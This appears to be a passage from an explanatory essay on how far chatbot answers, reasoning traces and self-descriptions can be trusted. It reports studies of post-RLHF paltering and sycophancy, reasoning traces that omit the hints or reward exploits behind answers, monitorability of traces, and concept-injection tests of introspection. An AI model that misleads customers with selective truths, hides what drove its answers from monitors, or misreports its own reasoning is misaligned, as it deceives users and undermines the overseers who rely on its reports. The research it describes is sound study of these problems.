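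The most damaging habit was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an assistant says that a fund has had strong returns and leaves out the risks. A customer who checked whether each sentence was true would have missed it. Liang and colleagues counted cases of paltering and estimated how much worse off customers were when a reply contained it, on a scale of how good their purchases turned out to be. The loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

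The study has limits. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a reward for immediate satisfaction is cruder than what a company would use today. On a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language rose by only 8 to 10%, and human judges hardly agreed about which replies contained them. As a remedy, several of the same researchers have proposed simulating the consequences of the customer's decision before collecting the rating. A customer would then rate the advice after finding out that her phone lacks 5G.

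### What a reader may infer

None of this means that chatbots' answers are usually wrong. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a holiday camp for his children on two awkward dates. It gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. Reinforcement learning can also make answers much more accurate when it rewards correct ones, as it did in the runs Kou and colleagues studied. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think the outputs are meaningless, accept that people can use them to gain true beliefs and knowledge.

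Klein didn't need to believe that GPT-5 was sincere. He needed its list to depend on which camps existed and had places, and he found out that it did when he looked them up. We can state what he needed exactly:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{false})}$$

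The last fraction measures how much the answer depends on the facts. For the shopping assistant's "yes" about phones listed with the feature versus those listed without it, the fraction was about 7.4 before RLHF and 1.4 after. When the fraction equals 1, the answer should not change what the reader believes.

This fraction differs from accuracy, which companies usually advertise. If nine in ten repairs succeed, a chatbot that writes "it works" after every one is right 90% of the time, but the sentence is no evidence that a repair succeeded. To find the fraction, somebody has to check what the chatbot writes after failed repairs.

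How closely a chatbot's statements depend on the facts also has to be found separately for each kind of claim. Its statements about Python syntax may depend on the facts very closely, because the training text was full of those facts and a program could check the answers. Its statement that a piece of code works depends on the facts if it ran the code. Its opinion of the user's writing may depend mostly on the user. In Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT was presumably reliable about what literary agents look for but was worthless about her essays, and its tone was the same throughout.

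Users can sometimes test whether a model's answer depends on the thing it describes, as a programmer does when she breaks a working function and asks about it again. Guinzburg could have sent ChatGPT a link to an empty page. If it had called that stunning too, she would have known that its praise didn't depend on her writing.

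## When reasoning traces and self-descriptions are read as reports

Guinzburg controlled what was on the page, so she could have tested ChatGPT's praise by giving it an empty one. Users have no such control over the inner states a chatbot describes. Suppose a coding assistant writes in its reasoning trace, "The loop skips the last item, so I'll change the range," and ends its reply with "I'm fairly sure this is right." To read these sentences as reports, the user has to assume that some state inside the model amounts to noticing the fault, that another amounts to being fairly sure, and that these states led to the words. Running the code won't confirm these assumptions, because the fix could be correct whatever produced the sentences.

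Training gives a reader little reason to assume that a model's reasoning traces and self-descriptions are accurate. A reward for the right final answer is the same whether or not the trace describes how the model got there. Raters may prefer self-descriptions that sound thoughtful or modest, but they can't see the states being described. People can also misreport their own thinking. In classic experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

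### The hint test

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer. Researchers usually can't tell what influenced an answer, so they add an influence of their own. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, this time adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
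3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the professor.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test like this with six kinds of hint for the paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

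Young repeated the test on 12 openly released models, asking each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was a user's opinion, an average of 53.9% of traces mentioned it, so a reader relying on the trace would often miss sycophancy.

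Most users read only the final answer, which is even less informative than the trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be so, but the hint may also be missing because an answer is usually much shorter than its trace and omits most of it.

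The percentages are also inexact. Young found that three ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some switches may also be unrelated to the hint. Suppose any small change to a prompt makes a model change its answer 12% of the time, equally often to each of the other three options. Then 4% of runs would reach the hinted option by accident. If 20% of runs switched to it in total, one in five of those switches would be accidental, and a trace that left out the hint in those cases would be accurate.

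*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that her professor favours D may look harder at D, find a good argument for it, and write down only the argument. She has left out why she looked, but the argument may still be what convinced her. A low score on the hint test shows that traces leave out some influences, so they are unreliable as complete explanations, but it doesn't show that the reasoning in them is invented.

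Anthropic has since said that its newer models no longer follow such hints, which would leave nothing for the test to measure. Others, however, have found that the test still mostly works.

### Traces about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trace has to be about the problem at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A\* had explored it, and a correct path. The record listed the cells the algorithm had considered and their costs, so a program could check every step of the records the trained models wrote. For a second set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with a search of a different maze.

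Models that learned from paths alone, with no records, solved only 10% of mazes without loops. The table shows the other models' results on new mazes of the kind they had trained on, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Mazes and training records | Solved, before and after | Solved mazes with a valid trace, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct records | 79.9% and 89.6% | 97.1% and 98.2% |
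| No loops, shuffled records | 83.3% and 99.5% | 0% and 0% |
| Loops allowed, correct records | 56.2% and 89.1% | 81.1% and 43.4% |
| Loops allowed, shuffled records | 89.1% and 98.5% | 0% and 0% |

Someone reading a trace from a model trained on shuffled records would see a search that didn't fit the maze, usually followed by a correct path. Reinforcement learning improved the answers in every row but made the traces less accurate in one of the two cases where they had been accurate before.

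The check is strict, because a single illegal step makes a whole trace invalid. These models also had only about 380 million parameters and had never learned English, so the experiment doesn't show that a commercial chatbot's traces are similarly irrelevant. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a pretrained eight-billion-parameter model. At the least, a model can benefit from writing a trace without using its content in the way a reader would expect.

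### Tasks that need a trace

One reply is that hints are too easy to follow. Choosing the option a professor recommends takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything about the professor. But a model can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it writes each token. If a task needs more, as multiplying two ten-digit numbers does, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Anyone who reads those results sees part of the computation. By the same argument, a model planning something complicated and harmful might have to do so in its trace.

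This is a good argument, but the maze models show that it needs a further condition. They did far better with a trace than without one, even when the trace was about another maze. So a model can need the extra tokens but not their content. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened Claude models' traces and inserted mistakes into them. They found that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

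People who monitor models for dangerous behaviour need reasoning traces to reveal the behaviour they are looking for, not to give a complete account of the reasoning. Researchers call this property monitorability, and traces can have it without being faithful. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its traces were poor explanations of its answers in general, but a monitor looking only for harmful influences would have caught most of those. A trace can also seem faithful and still omit the one factor a monitor needs to know about.

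In another study that Young cites, monitorability varied sharply between model families, so researchers who find one model's traces informative can't assume that another model's are too. Unusual words, like o3's "illusions", are a further reason not to assume this.

### "I feel" and "I am not conscious"

Chatbots also describe themselves outside their reasoning traces. A user who reads "I feel happy to help" or "I am not conscious" can't check the sentence against anything like a failed test or a list of real holiday camps. Pretraining data contains both kinds of sentence, since people write about their own feelings and write stories about machines with and without feelings. Later training makes one kind more likely, depending on what developers and raters prefer.

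Suppose one company rewards its chatbot for denying that it has feelings, and a rival rewards its own for claiming them. If the training works, each chatbot will give its trained answer whether or not it has feelings, so the answer is almost no evidence either way. People may find the denial easier to accept because it sounds modest, but training can produce either answer just as easily.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, accept that current self-reports are spurious for many reasons and propose a way to make them informative. Developers would train models to answer many questions about themselves that have known answers, while avoiding rewards that favour particular self-descriptions, and then ask about states such as desires and conscious experiences, where the answers are unknown. The developers would judge whether the training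 had worked by checking whether a model's reports were consistent across contexts and between similar models, how confident and resilient the reports were, and whether evidence from inside the model supported them.

The proposal depends on the model learning to examine its own states and applying that ability to the new questions. It might instead memorise facts about itself and use them to guess the answers. Consistent answers wouldn't rule this out, because a model thoroughly trained to give a denial would also give it consistently. The evidence from inside the model is therefore the most important part of the proposal.

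A model's correct report about itself may not depend on information that only the model has. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes results that undermine the claim that this was introspection. The model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting was. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

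### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, in which Lindsey changed models' internal states directly. He recorded a Claude model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting vector represents bread, and adding it to the model's activations strongly enough makes the model write about bread.

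Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added a vector like this one on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, the model might have inferred the injection from an out-of-place "bread" in its own reply.

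The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. The released models he tested produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." To check whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also injected them before unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yes answers didn't rise.

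Suppose researchers inject a concept on half of the trials, and the model denies an injection whenever it fails to detect one. A positive report would then be very strong evidence of an injection, because false alarms are so rare, but a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. We can't assume that "I feel" is also strong evidence, because nobody knows how often a chatbot would write it falsely.

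Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned what a model had meant to write. He inserted "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and when he asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to describe it as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. A follower of Grice may doubt that this state was an intention, especially since Lindsey had put it there, but the experiment shows how one could begin to test a chatbot's claims about what it meant.

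### What the models detect

The main objection is that the models may detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen strongly favored "neither". The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude model, which isn't available outside Anthropic.

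Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* by looking at the models' mistakes. They tested two large open models, Qwen and Llama, on 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But at one setting, an injection also led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

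Lederman and Mahowald think the models do detect a disturbance but then make up what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants made up their reasons. On this evidence, when a model says "I detect an injected thought, and it's about bread", the first half deserves more trust than the second. A single sentence can be partly a report and partly an invention, and a reader can't tell which part is which.

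Later work has found that models can sometimes also tell where a change occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the state at one of ten positions in a text, kept the text the same, and asked the model which position it was. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three models were right 44%, 54% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures overstate how well the models do in general. But they also identified one or two components in each model that helped to select the position, and redirecting those components to a different position often changed the answer to match.

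Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large could be very accurate without representing anything that way. This difference matters when deciding whether to call the ability introspection, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the report is true.

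### How training affects these reports

It is surprising that the models can detect injections, because nobody had rewarded them for it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces the ability to preference training. A pretrained Gemma model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it, and the pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject. So preference training can apparently create a link between a model's words and its inner states without rewarding that link.

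Training can also hide such a link. Macar and colleagues suspected that models trained to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed Gemma's internal direction associated with refusals, the model detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Many of its earlier denials had been false, even though it had the information needed to detect the injections.

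In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Yet when they converted the model's intermediate states into words, they found a clear "yes" that faded in the last few layers. Adding a document about how models might introspect raised the two probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. In a larger Llama model, the same document made the answers less accurate. A self-report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still change greatly with the prompt.

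This shows that a trained denial can hide something the model could have reported, but it doesn't establish whether "I am not conscious" is false.

Evidence from ordinary behaviour is mixed as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. In another study, though, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

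### States a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They measured how small changes in an internal state affect the model's chances of writing each token, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. These averages let them turn any internal state into a list of the words it generally makes the model more likely to write.

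The words often appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it recognising a bug in code it was reading, and in some safety evaluations they included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these states, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models can report and reason with a small set of representations, while most of their processing happens outside it. They compare this to conscious and unconscious processing in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

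If the list for a coding assistant contained "bug" while the assistant replied "I'm fairly sure this is right," researchers would have a reason to doubt the reply, one the user couldn't get from reading it. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence for the reply, because the method selects states by their tendency to produce words. The method also works only for concepts that a single token can express.

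### Changing the state to see whether the words follow

A self-report is credible to the extent that researchers can change the state it describes, keep the text the same, and find that the words change to match. In the notation Tiehen borrowed from Pearl, with *do* marking an intervention, the requirement is

$$P(\text{report} \mid do(\text{state})) > P(\text{report} \mid do(\text{no state}))$$

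Lindsey calls this grounding and lists it as one of four criteria for introspection. The report must also be accurate, must not rely on the model reading its own output, and must come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to produce the word. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

Reports of an injected thought meet the requirement in some models, at least as reports that something has changed. Reports of sampling temperature don't meet it, because they followed the prompt rather than the temperature setting. The hint test is only a partial substitute, because it changes the prompt and researchers must infer what changed inside the model. For the trace in which the model writes that the loop skips the last item, a better test would be to find the internal state that represents the fault, remove it, and see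 whether the sentence and the repair both disappear. If the sentence changed but the repair stayed the same, the sentence would not be a good explanation of the repair.

Passing the test on artificial injections doesn't guarantee that a model reports its ordinary states equally well, since injections can be much stronger and stranger than anything in normal use. Users can't run the test themselves, so they have to rely on results for the same model, the same kind of state and a similar prompt. They may find some for "I'm fairly sure", because researchers can compare expressed confidence with accuracy and look for an internal state that tracks it. Researchers can't yet run the test for "I feel" or "I am not conscious", because nobody knows which state they would have to change.
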